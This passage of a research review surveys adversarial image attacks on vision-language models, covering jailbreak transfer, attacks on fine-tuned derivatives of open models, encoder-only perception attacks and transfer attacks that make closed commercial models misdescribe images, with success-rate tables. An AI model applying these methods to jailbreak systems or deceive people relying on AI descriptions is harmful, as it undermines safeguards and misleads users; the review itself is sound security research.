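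$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{H-1}{2}\,t^2\right)$$

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically represent each token with 4,096 numbers. With that many numbers, the surviving effect averages about 1.2% of the original, in either direction, and the chance that it reaches 10% is below three in a billion.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but applying it to images takes an extra step. Pixels are an input, so two VLMs that gave the same output for every combination of image and text would be jailbroken by exactly the same images. Gupta and colleagues address this by focusing on the language model inside the VLM. Its native data is text, and it receives an image as vectors from a connector, which they compare to a brain implant. They therefore treat an image jailbreak as a representation-space attack that enters through pixels. Whether this description is fair depends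 on how differently VLMs' connectors translate the same image, which has to be tested experimentally. The researchers also concede that real networks differ by more than a random rotation.

### Tests on classifiers, language models and VLMs

Their cleanest experiment used image classifiers, which have long been vulnerable to transferred pixel attacks. The team trained ten copies of a small standard classifier, each about 95% accurate, that differed only in their random starting values. They then looked for a single change that would make a classifier assign 20 pictures from one class to another. A change to the pixels worked about as well on the other copies as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. A change to the network's internal activations worked just as well on the attacked copies but mostly failed on the others. Optimizing on up to seven copies at once did not improve transfer,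 much as optimizing on groups of eight VLMs had not. Changes at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the copies had not yet diverged much there.

For language models, the researchers compared text suffixes with "soft prompts", which are vectors fed straight into the model in place of words. They optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors on each of eight models and tested them on other models that use vectors of the same length. Hardly any transferred. But the soft prompts were unreliable even on the models they were built for, which makes the result less decisive. The result also doesn't separate the two explanations, because a soft prompt both acts on the model's internals and gives the optimizer far more freedom than a text suffix does, with 327,680 values to adjust (80 vectors of 4,096 numbers each).

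For the VLM experiment, the team returned to Prismatic, optimizing GCG suffixes on pairs of VLMs and testing them, without any image, on 14 others. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100% across those other models. It tended to be higher when the target used the same language model as the source, and the vision encoder made little difference. The earlier failures therefore can't be explained just by these VLMs being hard to attack from outside. But because the input had no image, the experiment essentially tested the language models.

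Text jailbreaks do not transfer dependably either. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 33 existing text jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests across 20 open-weight language models. They measured the similarity of two models by how often both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. Strong jailbreaks transferred reliably between highly similar models, but results varied widely between dissimilar ones. Internal similarity therefore matters for data-space attacks too, and the two kinds of attack are less distinct than the proof suggests.

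### When transfer returned

If mismatched representations prevent transfer, aligning them should restore it. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model separately on three datasets and saved copies during training, which produced 13 related models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the other models as on the model they were optimized on.

The researchers measured the similarity between models' internal vectors in two ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely two models' vectors for the same input point in the same direction. It was above 0.9 for any two of the related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs that have similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other, and rotating one model's vectors doesn't change it. Some pairs of independent models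 had a CKA as high as 0.99. These models organized inputs in nearly the same way, but their vectors pointed in unrelated directions, as in the proof. Similar organization isn't enough for an attacker who wants to reuse internal vectors, because the directions would also need to match.

The researchers compared how VLMs represented 100 ordinary images at several points in each model. Right after the connector, no two VLMs had closely matching vectors. By the last layer of the language model, VLMs built on the same language model had similar vectors again. The researchers then skipped the encoder and connector and optimized the vectors that enter the language model directly. These attacks transferred to other VLMs. Together with the failure on the two-stage model, this result makes the connector the most likely obstacle to transferring image jailbreaks.

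An outsider can't use that last attack on a closed model, because a commercial service accepts pictures and not vectors. A more practical route would be to make the surrogate resemble the target. Angell and colleagues did this for text jailbreaks by training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. This made the models' representations more similar, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the original. Many services would answer such requests without flagging them, although some restrict training on their answers. It is unclear whether imitating a VLM's answers would also make the connectors more similar. Two connectors can support the same descriptions of ordinary pictures and still respond differently to an image unlike any in the training data.

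### What the experiments leave open

Neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues attacked a commercial model with an optimized image. The models they attacked were small and are now old, and most had connectors trained on modest public datasets. Closed models might be harder to attack because of additional filters and safety training, or easier because larger models resemble one another more. Gupta and colleagues point to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models' internal representations converge as the models grow. Angell and colleagues found that similarity predicted attack transfer more closely among language models with at least 14 billion parameters. If connectors converge too, the protection seen in these experiments would shrink even without better attacks.

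Recent evidence doesn't show that happening yet, at least for a related kind of attack. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested images that make a shopping agent select the attacker's product. Images optimized on one model family succeeded on other families only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time. The images often shifted the other model's confidence, but not enough to control what it did.

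Schaeffer and colleagues also used fairly simple attacks, with a standard optimizer, and say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated methods. They say they are not claiming that transferable attacks don't exist, only that they largely failed to find them "despite serious efforts".

Their images also had to work for any harmful request, which is demanding. Gupta and colleagues note that reported successes often had easier goals, such as producing a particular sentence or generally toxic text, but they are unsure which difference matters most. A real attacker may need an answer to only one request and could build an image just for that. Rando and colleagues tried this, and the results were no better, at 0% on the larger Chameleon and 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6.

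## Controlled experiments: closed systems that share components with open models

Training a VLM from scratch is expensive, so many companies start from an open-weight model, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) and sell access to the result. Others train their own language model and attach it to a public vision encoder. Both kinds of product are closed, but an attacker can download the open model or encoder they were built from.

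### Which gradients the attacker gets back

A white-box attacker finds out how the loss responds to each pixel by multiplying three quantities:

$$\nabla_I\,\mathrm{loss} = J_f^{\top}\, J_M^{\top}\, g$$

Here $J_f$ describes how the vision encoder's vectors change with the pixels, $J_M$ how the connector's output changes with those vectors, and $g$ how the loss changes with the connector's output. The last of these depends on the language model.

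If a product reuses a public encoder unchanged, the attacker knows the encoder's Jacobian $J_f$ exactly and has to guess the rest. The attacker can then push the encoder's vectors in a chosen direction, which is most of what a perception attack requires, but can't calculate which pixel changes would make "Sure" a more likely first word.

If the product is a private fine-tune, its weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\theta_0$ is public and $\Delta$ is the change from the company's own training. The attacker can compute all three quantities only for $\theta_0$, so each is slightly wrong for the product. The attack works on the product only if the image still has its intended effect after $\Delta$ is added to the weights.

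The two cases often overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) points out that many training pipelines freeze the vision encoder and update only the connector and language model. A private fine-tune made this way contains an exact copy of the public encoder and closely related versions of the public connector and language model.

Text jailbreaks give a first indication of how much of its parent's vulnerability a fine-tuned model inherits. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) used GCG to build jailbreaks on several public language models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Jailbreaks built on a model's own parent worked significantly better than those built on unrelated models. A simple linear classifier using only the parent's internal vectors could also help predict which jailbreaks would still work after fine-tuning, so an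 attacker could select promising ones without querying the product.

### Image jailbreaks on private fine-tunes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding test with images in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, and then attacked the fine-tuned models using only the originals. The attacker knows which public model the target was fine-tuned from, but doesn't know the target's training data, training procedure or final weights, and can't query it while building the image.

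One fine-tuning dataset contained 205,000 general questions and answers about images. The other had 3,927 examples that teach a model to reason about safety and refuse harmful requests. A developer can use either dataset to retrain the language model alone, the language model with either the connector or the encoder, or the whole system.

An ordinary optimized image kept some of its effect while the encoder stayed frozen, but retraining the encoder reduced its success rate to zero. Retraining the connector made almost no difference, which is surprising because experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues had pointed to the connector as the main obstacle. The two findings are compatible because the connectors in Schaeffer's experiments entered joint training with different values, whereas fine-tuning here only adjusted an already trained connector.

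The Simulated Ensemble Attack tries to make an image that tolerates changes to the encoder. At every optimization step, it adds fresh random noise to the public encoder's weights:

$$\Theta = \Theta_0 + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, (\sigma s)^2\big)$$

$\Theta_0$ stands for the public weights, $s$ for the spread of the weights in each layer, and $\sigma$ for the noise level, which the researchers set at 0.3. Each draw represents one way the developer might have changed the encoder, so the image has to work on a range of encoders close to the public one. The method thus uses one public model to make rough substitutes for the eight closely related models that made transfer work in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments.

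The attack also adds text to each harmful request, instructing the model to begin its answer with a particular compliant phrase. The table gives success rates for 520 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter model, before and after safety training, with no limit on how much the attack could alter the images.

| Parts retrained for safety | Added text alone | Ordinary optimized image | Simulated Ensemble Attack |
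|---|---|---|---|
| None (the public original) | 15.0% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 2.3% | 43.1% | 93.1% |
| Language model and connector | 1.5% | 46.3% | 92.6% |
| Language model and encoder | 1.9% | 0.0% | 89.2% |
| Everything | 1.9% | 0.0% | 86.5% |

On the smaller model, the full attack did even better, with 96.4% after everything had been retrained.

These figures overstate the effect of the image alone. When Wang and colleagues removed the added text, the success rate on the fully retrained 7-billion-parameter model fell from 86.5% to 17.7%. When they kept the text but removed the noise, it fell to 1.9%, the same as with the text alone. The simulated changes are therefore essential, but most of the success depends on combining them with a text instruction that the user has to type. A user attempting a jailbreak can easily type it, but 17.7% is the better figure to compare with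 the near-zero transfer of image jailbreaks between unrelated models.

The scoring is also generous, since any answer with the compliant opening and no stock refusal phrase counts as a success. The added text asks for that opening, so a model could write it and follow it with something useless, and the answer would still count. Nguyen and colleagues' results on translated requests show how far such a rule can overstate harm. Nobody has rescored these answers with a strict judge, so the share that would help a criminal could be much lower than 86.5%.

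A second experiment avoids both problems. The researchers gave the fully retrained model 1,225 sentence openings known to provoke toxic continuations, together with an image and no added instruction. A standard classifier flagged 15.1% of the continuations as toxic when there was no attack, 8.2% with an ordinary optimized image and 58.2% with an image from the new method. A second classifier flagged 5.4%, 0.9% and 49.5%, respectively. The retrained model therefore did inherit the weakness, and the image alone can trigger it. But abusive text is easier to elicit than working instructions for a crime, and half of the image's optimization was aimed at eliciting hateful and violent sentences.

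Ordinary fine-tuning may concern a developer more than the findings above. Without an attack, the original 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 0.4% of the harmful requests. After the researchers retrained only its language model on the general dataset, which had nothing to do with crime, it failed to refuse 45.4%, so an attacker would not need an optimized image for nearly half of the requests. When the researchers retrained the whole model on this dataset, the full attack succeeded 91.2% of the time.

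However, Wang and colleagues report that their images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family, although they give no figures. They also acknowledge that companies often fine-tune on millions of examples, far more than either of their datasets contained. A product that differs more from the open model it was built on may be harder to attack in this way, but nobody has measured how much it must differ.

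### Perception attacks when the encoder is identical

An attacker who has only the encoder can try to make its vectors useless. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes a picture until the vectors for its patches point in directions as different as possible from the original ones. The attacker doesn't need the connector or the language model, and doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

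They tested it on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on OpenFlamingo, all of which use the same CLIP encoder. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. Good systems can score above 100. With a perturbation budget of only 4, the average score on a standard set of photographs fell from 104.8 to 5.8. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 33.3% to 8.1%.

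For the smaller LLaVA model, the study also reports white-box attacks, which used all the weights. This allows a rare direct measurement of how much protection secrecy adds once the encoder is public. Captions scored 115.5 without an attack, 7.1 under the encoder-only attack, 3.1 under the best white-box attack and 13.1 under another. Hiding the connector and language model therefore gave captions almost no protection. It helped somewhat more on the questions about text, where accuracy fell to 10.1% under the encoder-only attack and to zero when the attack used all the weights. When Mei and colleagues added the language model to their own attack, the run took almost four times as long and the results barely changed.

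Mei and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. If the connector is linear, with weight matrix $W$, then a change $\Delta z$ in the encoder's vectors changes the language model's input by at least

$$\lVert \Delta z\, W \rVert \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \lVert \Delta z \rVert$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ can shrink a vector. As long as that factor is above zero, a linear connector can weaken a disturbance but can't cancel it. The researchers report a value of about 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5. However, that model's connector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so no single factor of this kind describes it and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Better evidence comes from their measurements, in which larger disturbances of the encoder's vectors also produced larger ones after the connector. Even a large change in the language model's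 input doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. The same disturbance hurt answers to questions less than it hurt captions, and Mei and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the words of the question and less on the picture in that task.

The attack's effect also depends on which vectors it targets. CLIP produces a summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch. Some earlier attacks targeted the summary vector, but LLaVA mostly uses the patch vectors. With a budget of 2, attacking the summary vector lowered the caption score to 43.6, while attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 10.8. A weak result with a shared encoder may therefore mean only that the attacker targeted the wrong output. *PA-Attack* further improves the targeting by pushing the patch vectors towards the average vectors of very dissimilar pictures, and reports an average drop of 75.1% across tasks and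 models.

All of these attacks are untargeted, but the dishonest seller with the cracked phone needs a targeted one that makes buyers' assistants report an intact screen. An arbitrary error, such as describing a bear at a dinner table, would only confuse buyers. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* tested both kinds of attack on four open-weight VLMs, using gradients from each model's own encoder. At a budget of about 13, untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Targeted attacks, which tried to make the model describe a particular, randomly chosen second picture, succeeded 41% of the time on IBM's Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision.

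That gap is only thin evidence that the private parts protect against chosen errors, because the attack ran for only 50 steps and the study gives no white-box success rate for comparison. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attempt to optimize through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, while the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds. Making a model mistake a dog in a meadow for a bedside lamp is also harder than making it miss a crack.

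The encoder made up 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in these four models. It makes up less than 1% of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which uses the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter one. A company could keep more than 99% of the larger model's parameters secret, and an attacker would still have everything needed to spoil its captions.

### Perception attacks when the encoders differ

Mei and colleagues also tested their images on three VLMs with other encoders, using a budget of 16. They built some images on the original CLIP encoder and others on FARE, a version of CLIP trained to give an altered picture nearly the same vectors as the clean one. The numbers are caption scores, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

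| Image built on | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Original CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Using a different encoder protected mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL almost completely against images built on the original CLIP, but considerably less against images built on FARE, a robust encoder that anyone can download. Testing with CLIP alone would therefore have overstated the protection. Mei and colleagues think images built on FARE transfer better because a robust encoder ignores superficial changes, so the optimizer has to alter features that carry meaning, which other encoders also use. Their measurements fit this account, since images built on FARE strongly disturbed the original CLIP's vectors, while images built on CLIP hardly moved FARE's.

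FARE can also stand in for a private encoder derived from a public one, in this case CLIP. At a budget of 8, images built on CLIP lowered the caption score of a LLaVA model that used FARE only from 102.4 to 100.4. Images built on TeCoA, another public version of CLIP with robust training, lowered it to 25.1. The attacker needed only a public encoder with similar training, not the private encoder or the one it was derived from. Most companies don't train their encoders for robustness, so the result may not hold for more common kinds of fine-tuning.

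Some encoders make poor surrogates for attacking other models. When Mei and colleagues built images on the large, specialized encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, the images lowered those models' caption scores to 9.1 and 19.3 but had almost no effect on other models. LLaVA, for example, scored 114.5 and 119.4 on them, compared with 115.5 without an attack in the main experiment. A leak of one company's specialized encoder might endanger that company's products without helping attackers much against anyone else's.

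The researchers suggest that these encoders adapt so closely to their own language models that they stop representing images as other encoders do. Their evidence is that the three encoders' vectors form separate clusters on a two-dimensional map. This evidence is weak, because encoders that organize images in the same way would also form separate clusters if their vectors pointed in unrelated directions, as Gupta and colleagues found with language models. Transfer also failed in only one direction, since images built on the specialized encoders didn't work on ordinary ones, but images built on FARE worked on the specialized ones.

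Zhang and colleagues looked for image features that matter to many models. They first compared the patches that were most important to different models. Of all the patches in the top fifth for either CLIP or LLaVA, only about 11% were in the top fifth for both, even though LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP model. Two random selections would overlap about as much. An attack that concentrates on the patches most important to its surrogate may therefore put much of its perturbation on patches that matter little to the target.

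Their Grounding-Driven Attack uses a caption for guidance instead. A captioning model describes the picture in a short sentence, and a public tool finds the regions that match the description. The attack uses more of its budget on those regions, such as the dog in a photograph of a dog on grass. It then pushes the image's vectors away from those of the caption and the original image, with an extra push on the patches that match each noun.

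With CLIP as the surrogate, a nominal budget of 8 and an AI judge deciding whether the new caption still fitted the picture, the attack had these success rates:

| Target | Target's encoder | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14, as in the surrogate | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, as in the surrogate | 55.4% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own encoder | 39.0% |
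| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% |

The first two rows differ by more than LLaVA differs from any model with a different encoder, possibly because the label "CLIP ViT-L/14" covers more than one set of weights. The standard release of LLaVA-1.5 uses a variant for larger images, so the surrogate may have been similar to its encoder but not identical. The judge was also lenient, accepting any caption that could reasonably describe the image, even an incomplete one.

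A cleaner comparison keeps LLaVA as the target and changes the surrogate. The success rate was 55.4% with the matching CLIP model, 36.6% with a smaller CLIP model, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. Attacks made without the matching encoder therefore succeeded between a third and two-thirds less often. This reduction is much smaller than the one for image jailbreaks, which almost always fail to transfer between models that share only an encoder.

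Two details complicate these numbers. The nominal budget of 8 is an average over the picture, so pixels in the important regions can change by more than 8. When Zhang and colleagues spread the budget evenly, success on LLaVA fell to 48.8%. The study also gives no error rate for captions of unaltered pictures. On questions about text in images, LLaVA failed 51.2% of the time without an attack and 64.2% with one. The attack raised its failure rate much more on a simple classification task, from 7.2% to 65.2%. InternVL3 has a different encoder, but its failure rate on that task also rose, from 17.2% to 67.4%, so the mismatch gave no visible protection there.

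### Which closed products share parts with open models

The practical relevance of these experiments depends on how much real products share with open models. The developers of open-weight models usually name their encoders. LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL all paired public encoders with different language models, and MiniGPT-4 took its encoder from BLIP-2. Newer families such as InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have their own encoders, but their weights are also public, so anyone can use those encoders as surrogates.

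Companies document their closed products in much less detail. In the clearest case, Alibaba describes its hosted service Qwen3.5-Plus as the version corresponding to its open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The weights may not be identical, but an attacker would reasonably start by assuming they are. This doesn't show that Alibaba's fully closed models use the same encoder, although reusing one would save money.

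Google says that its open-weight Gemma models come from the same research and technology as Gemini, its closed family. Gemma 3, released in 2025, uses a version of SigLIP, Google's public encoder. Gemini may contain something similar, but neither statement establishes this. Meta based the encoder of its open-weight Llama 4 on MetaCLIP, another public family, but this doesn't establish what its closed models contain either. Zhang and colleagues describe the encoders of modern VLMs as diverse and often proprietary, and treated the OpenAI and Google models they attacked as black boxes.

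Private fine-tunes are probably the most common case and the hardest to count. Tan and colleagues mention customer service, document processing and code generation as uses of fine-tuned Llama 3 models. Companies often have little reason to say which model they started from, but they can't always hide it. Meta's Llama licences require companies that build products on the models to display the words "Built with Llama". A company that relies partly on keeping its fine-tuning secret may therefore have to reveal which open model attackers could use as a surrogate.

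### What protection is left

How much protection closed weights give depends on which part the company shares and what the attacker wants. In the table, "little" means the attacks came close to white-box results or would be expected to.

| What the product shares with a public model | Protection against perception attacks | Protection against image jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | None | None beyond filters and monitoring |
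| A parent VLM, with the encoder frozen | Little, because the encoder is identical | Partial against ordinary images, little against the Simulated Ensemble Attack |
| A parent VLM, with the encoder retrained | Unknown for ordinary fine-tuning | Strong against ordinary images, much weaker against the Simulated Ensemble Attack |
| The encoder only | Little against spoiled descriptions, unclear against chosen ones | Strong in the tests on small open models |
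| Nothing | Partial, and dependent on the surrogate | Strong in the tests on small open models |

The jailbreak entries for a shared encoder are based on attacks that optimized for compliant words. An attacker who has the encoder could instead make an image whose vectors imitate those of a picture that already works as a jailbreak, such as a photograph of a written instruction. This would turn the jailbreak into a perception attack, and the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule it out.

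The most useful missing number is a white-box success rate for the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues attacked these models only without access to their weights, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 17.7% and 100% comes from keeping the weights secret and how much from better safety training. A developer could measure this in a few days by running the same attack on its own weights, using a strict judge and including an unoptimized image as a control.

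These studies did not test attacks on a commercial product known to be derived from a particular open-weight VLM. Such a test, done with the vendor's permission, would show whether larger fine-tuning datasets, input filters and image resizing weaken attacks developed on the open model. The cracked-phone case also needs a separate test, in which an image optimized on a public encoder is used to cause a small, chosen misreading in a product whose owner has retrained that encoder in the usual way.

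## Tests on commercial models: images that change what the model sees

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say which encoders their closed models use, so outsiders can't compute gradients on any part of these models. Since at least 2023, researchers have attacked them with images built entirely using public encoders. The early attacks rarely made a model see what the attacker chose. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 often do, including on closed models where the early ones still fail.

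### Building the image without the target

Suppose an attacker wants a closed model to describe a photograph of a dog as a city bus. They download several public encoders and find a photograph of a bus. An algorithm then adjusts the dog photograph, within the perturbation budget, until every encoder gives it nearly the same vector as the bus. It looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\ f_j(x_{\mathrm{target}})\big)$$

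where $x$ is the dog photograph, $x_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the bus, and $f_1$ to $f_m$ are the public encoders. The attacker then sends the finished image to the closed model and asks for a description.

The formula doesn't include the closed model, so the attacker needs neither its weights nor its answers. The attacker only needs a reason to expect that the closed model's encoder will respond to the altered dog as the public ones do. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that it should, because every VLM has to identify the main objects in a picture, whatever data it was trained on. If the changes contain recognizable features of a bus, an unfamiliar encoder should respond to them too.

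Researchers usually score an attack by having the closed model describe both the altered photograph and the target. A judge model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The researchers tell it to compare the main subjects and ignore fine detail. Descriptions that share only a general theme should get 0.3 to 0.5, and descriptions of the same subject with some details missing should get 0.5 to 0.7. Researchers choose different thresholds above which an attack counts as successful.

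### Why the early attacks failed

Li and colleagues examined failed images from three earlier attacks, including AttackVLM, a 2023 method that matches one whole picture to another. The pixel changes looked like evenly spread noise and contained no recognizable piece of the target. Closed models often described the images vaguely, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Between 6% and 76% of the failed images drew such answers, depending on the attack and the model. These answers count as failures in a targeted test, but some would count as successes in an untargeted one.

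Their own attack, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the dog photograph at every step, keeping between half and all of it. It then enlarges the crop and matches it to the target or a crop of the target. Because the bus-like features have to work wherever the crop falls, the changes gather into recognizable shapes, especially near the centre.

In the researchers' comparison, matching whole pictures produced the highest similarity on the public surrogate encoders but the lowest success rate on the models under attack, which suggests that it fitted the surrogates too closely. M-Attack used three versions of CLIP as surrogates and succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, then among OpenAI's leading models.

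### M-Attack-V2

Several of the same researchers then found an inefficiency in M-Attack. Zhao and colleagues report that the gradients from two successive crops were almost unrelated, even when the crops shared most of their pixels, because a small shift of the crop changes the contents of every patch. Each step therefore pushed the image in a direction that the next step hardly reinforced.

M-Attack-V2, released in February 2026 and revised in October, averages the gradient over $K = 10$ crops before each step. If single-crop gradients vary around their shared direction with variance $\sigma^2$, and their deviations have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average is at most

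$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

If the deviations were uncorrelated, ten crops would cut the variance to a tenth. In practice, the cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from about 0 to about 0.2, which is a modest improvement but compounds over 300 steps. The new version also matches the image to two extra pictures that resemble the target, reuses gradients from earlier steps, and replaces the three CLIP encoders with four that use different patch sizes.

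The table gives success rates in percent for M-Attack-V2 and older attacks on the same closed models, with a budget of 16 and a success threshold of 0.3. Each rate comes from 100 pairs of source and target pictures, except in the last row.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (2023), best of three versions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
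| SSA-CWA (2023) | 11 | 12 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 26 |
| AnyAttack (2025) | 28 | 19 | 22 | 31 | 34 | 49 |
| M-Attack (2025) | 40 | 40 | 24 | 85 | 88 | 95 |
| M-Attack-V2 (2026) | 60 | 61 | 76 | 97 | 95 | 98 |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 73 | 75 | 83 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | 53 | 52 | 61 | not tested | 88 | 97 |

The two additional surrogates are DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open-weight VLM. Neither has any known connection to the GPT-6 models, yet adding them raised the attack's success rate on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol by 13 and 14 percentage points, respectively. An attacker's chances therefore depend partly on which models other organizations publish, which the developer of a closed model cannot control.

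With only 100 pairs, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 1,000-pair check is more precise, and its rates for the GPT-6 models are 7 to 15 points lower. The best estimate for GPT-6 Astra with four CLIP encoders is therefore 53%. The 73% with six surrogates comes from the smaller set and may also be somewhat high. The ranking of the attacks didn't change in the larger test, where no older attack exceeded 36% on any GPT-6 model.

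### What the comparison says about secrecy

AttackVLM fails against GPT-6 Astra at least 98% of the time, so an evaluator who used only that attack might have credited the secret weights with protecting the model. M-Attack-V2 has no more access to those weights, but it fails only about half the time, or about a quarter of the time with six surrogates. Both tests use the same model, budget, judge and threshold, so much of the apparent protection came from the weakness of the older attack.

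Hiding the weights of Claude Sonnet 5.5 prevented at most 1 to 3 successful attacks on the 100 pairs at this threshold, because transfer attacks already succeeded on the rest. For GPT-6 Astra, the limit is 27 with six surrogates. The true numbers may be smaller, because a white-box attack might also fail on some of the remaining pairs, and better transfer attacks might succeed on others.

AttackVLM's low success rates also serve as a rough control. Its images are altered in about the same way but hardly ever produce the target, so the judge rarely finds a match by accident. False positives likely account for at most about 5 percentage points of M-Attack-V2's success rates.

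Recent attacks can be weak. Zhao and colleagues also tried SGHA-Attack, another method from 2026, which succeeded at most 4% of the time on any of the six models. A developer who ran a safety test using only this attack could have concluded that all six were secure.

A smaller perturbation budget weakens the attack more on some models than on others. At a budget of 4, M-Attack-V2 succeeded at most 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 57% of the time on Grok 4.7. At a budget of 8, it still succeeded 98% of the time on Grok 4.7, about twice as often as on the GPT-6 models.

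Newer attacks succeed more often than older ones without being more conspicuous. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 40 altered pictures, ten from each of four attacks at a budget of 16, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the AnyAttack pictures, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, and about 30% of those from each version of M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick half the pictures, the test ranks the attacks but doesn't measure how often people would notice one in ordinary use.

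### Three more attacks on closed models

Three other studies from 2026 kept the basic design but changed what the algorithm matches. Each used 1,000 pairs, a budget of 16 and a stricter success threshold of 0.5.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that the vectors of neighbouring patches are very similar, so matching them mostly repeats information already in the summary vector. Their attack, FRA-Attack, separates what all patches share from what varies between them and adds a loss for the variation.

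FRA-Attack also filters the gradient before every step. It splits the gradient into patterns ranging from coarse to fine and multiplies each by $(1-d)^{1.5}$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the coarsest pattern to 1 for the finest. The fine patterns tend to reflect quirks of the surrogate, so weakening them should make the image depend less on that model. Removing this filter lowered success on GPT-5.4 from 44.5% to 39.0%.

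*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAF-Attack. The attack starts with a coarse version of the target, 56 pixels on each side, then moves to 112 and 224 pixels, which fixes the broad layout before the details. The attack also matches vectors from the encoders' intermediate layers, choosing layers whose gradients agree with those of the surrogates as a group. In a test on 100 pairs, leaving out the intermediate layers reduced the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%.

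*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called IAU-FOA. It groups each picture's patches into ten clusters and matches the clusters of one picture to those of the other, giving less weight to clusters with no good match. It also varies the brightness and colour balance during optimization, so that the image doesn't rely on how one surrogate responds to particular lighting.

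All three teams tested GPT-5.4 and reran several older attacks on it, so their measurements can be checked against one another. The numbers are success rates in percent.

| Attack | FRA-Attack study | PRAF-Attack study | IAU-FOA study |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4 | 23.0 | 21.9 |
| FOA-Attack, a forerunner of IAU-FOA | 27.3 | 27.6 | 29.6 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.3 |
| The study's own attack | 44.5 | 60.8 | 67.2 |

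Results for the older attacks differ by less than three points between studies. The PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA studies share an author, Xiaojun Jia, but the FRA-Attack team is separate. The similar results make it unlikely that the high success rates on closed models come from one laboratory's lucky choice of images or a faulty judge.

The ranking of the newest attacks is less reliable. Two studies compared M-Attack-V2 with a rival, MPCAttack, each using the same surrogates for both attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models, while Jia and colleagues found the two almost level on GPT-5.4, at 38.3% and 39.0%. Differences in target models and thresholds may explain some of this disagreement, but researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. Yuan and colleagues, for example, ran M-Attack-V2 without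 its extra target pictures because they considered these outside help. Published rates for rival attacks are therefore best read as lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve with them.

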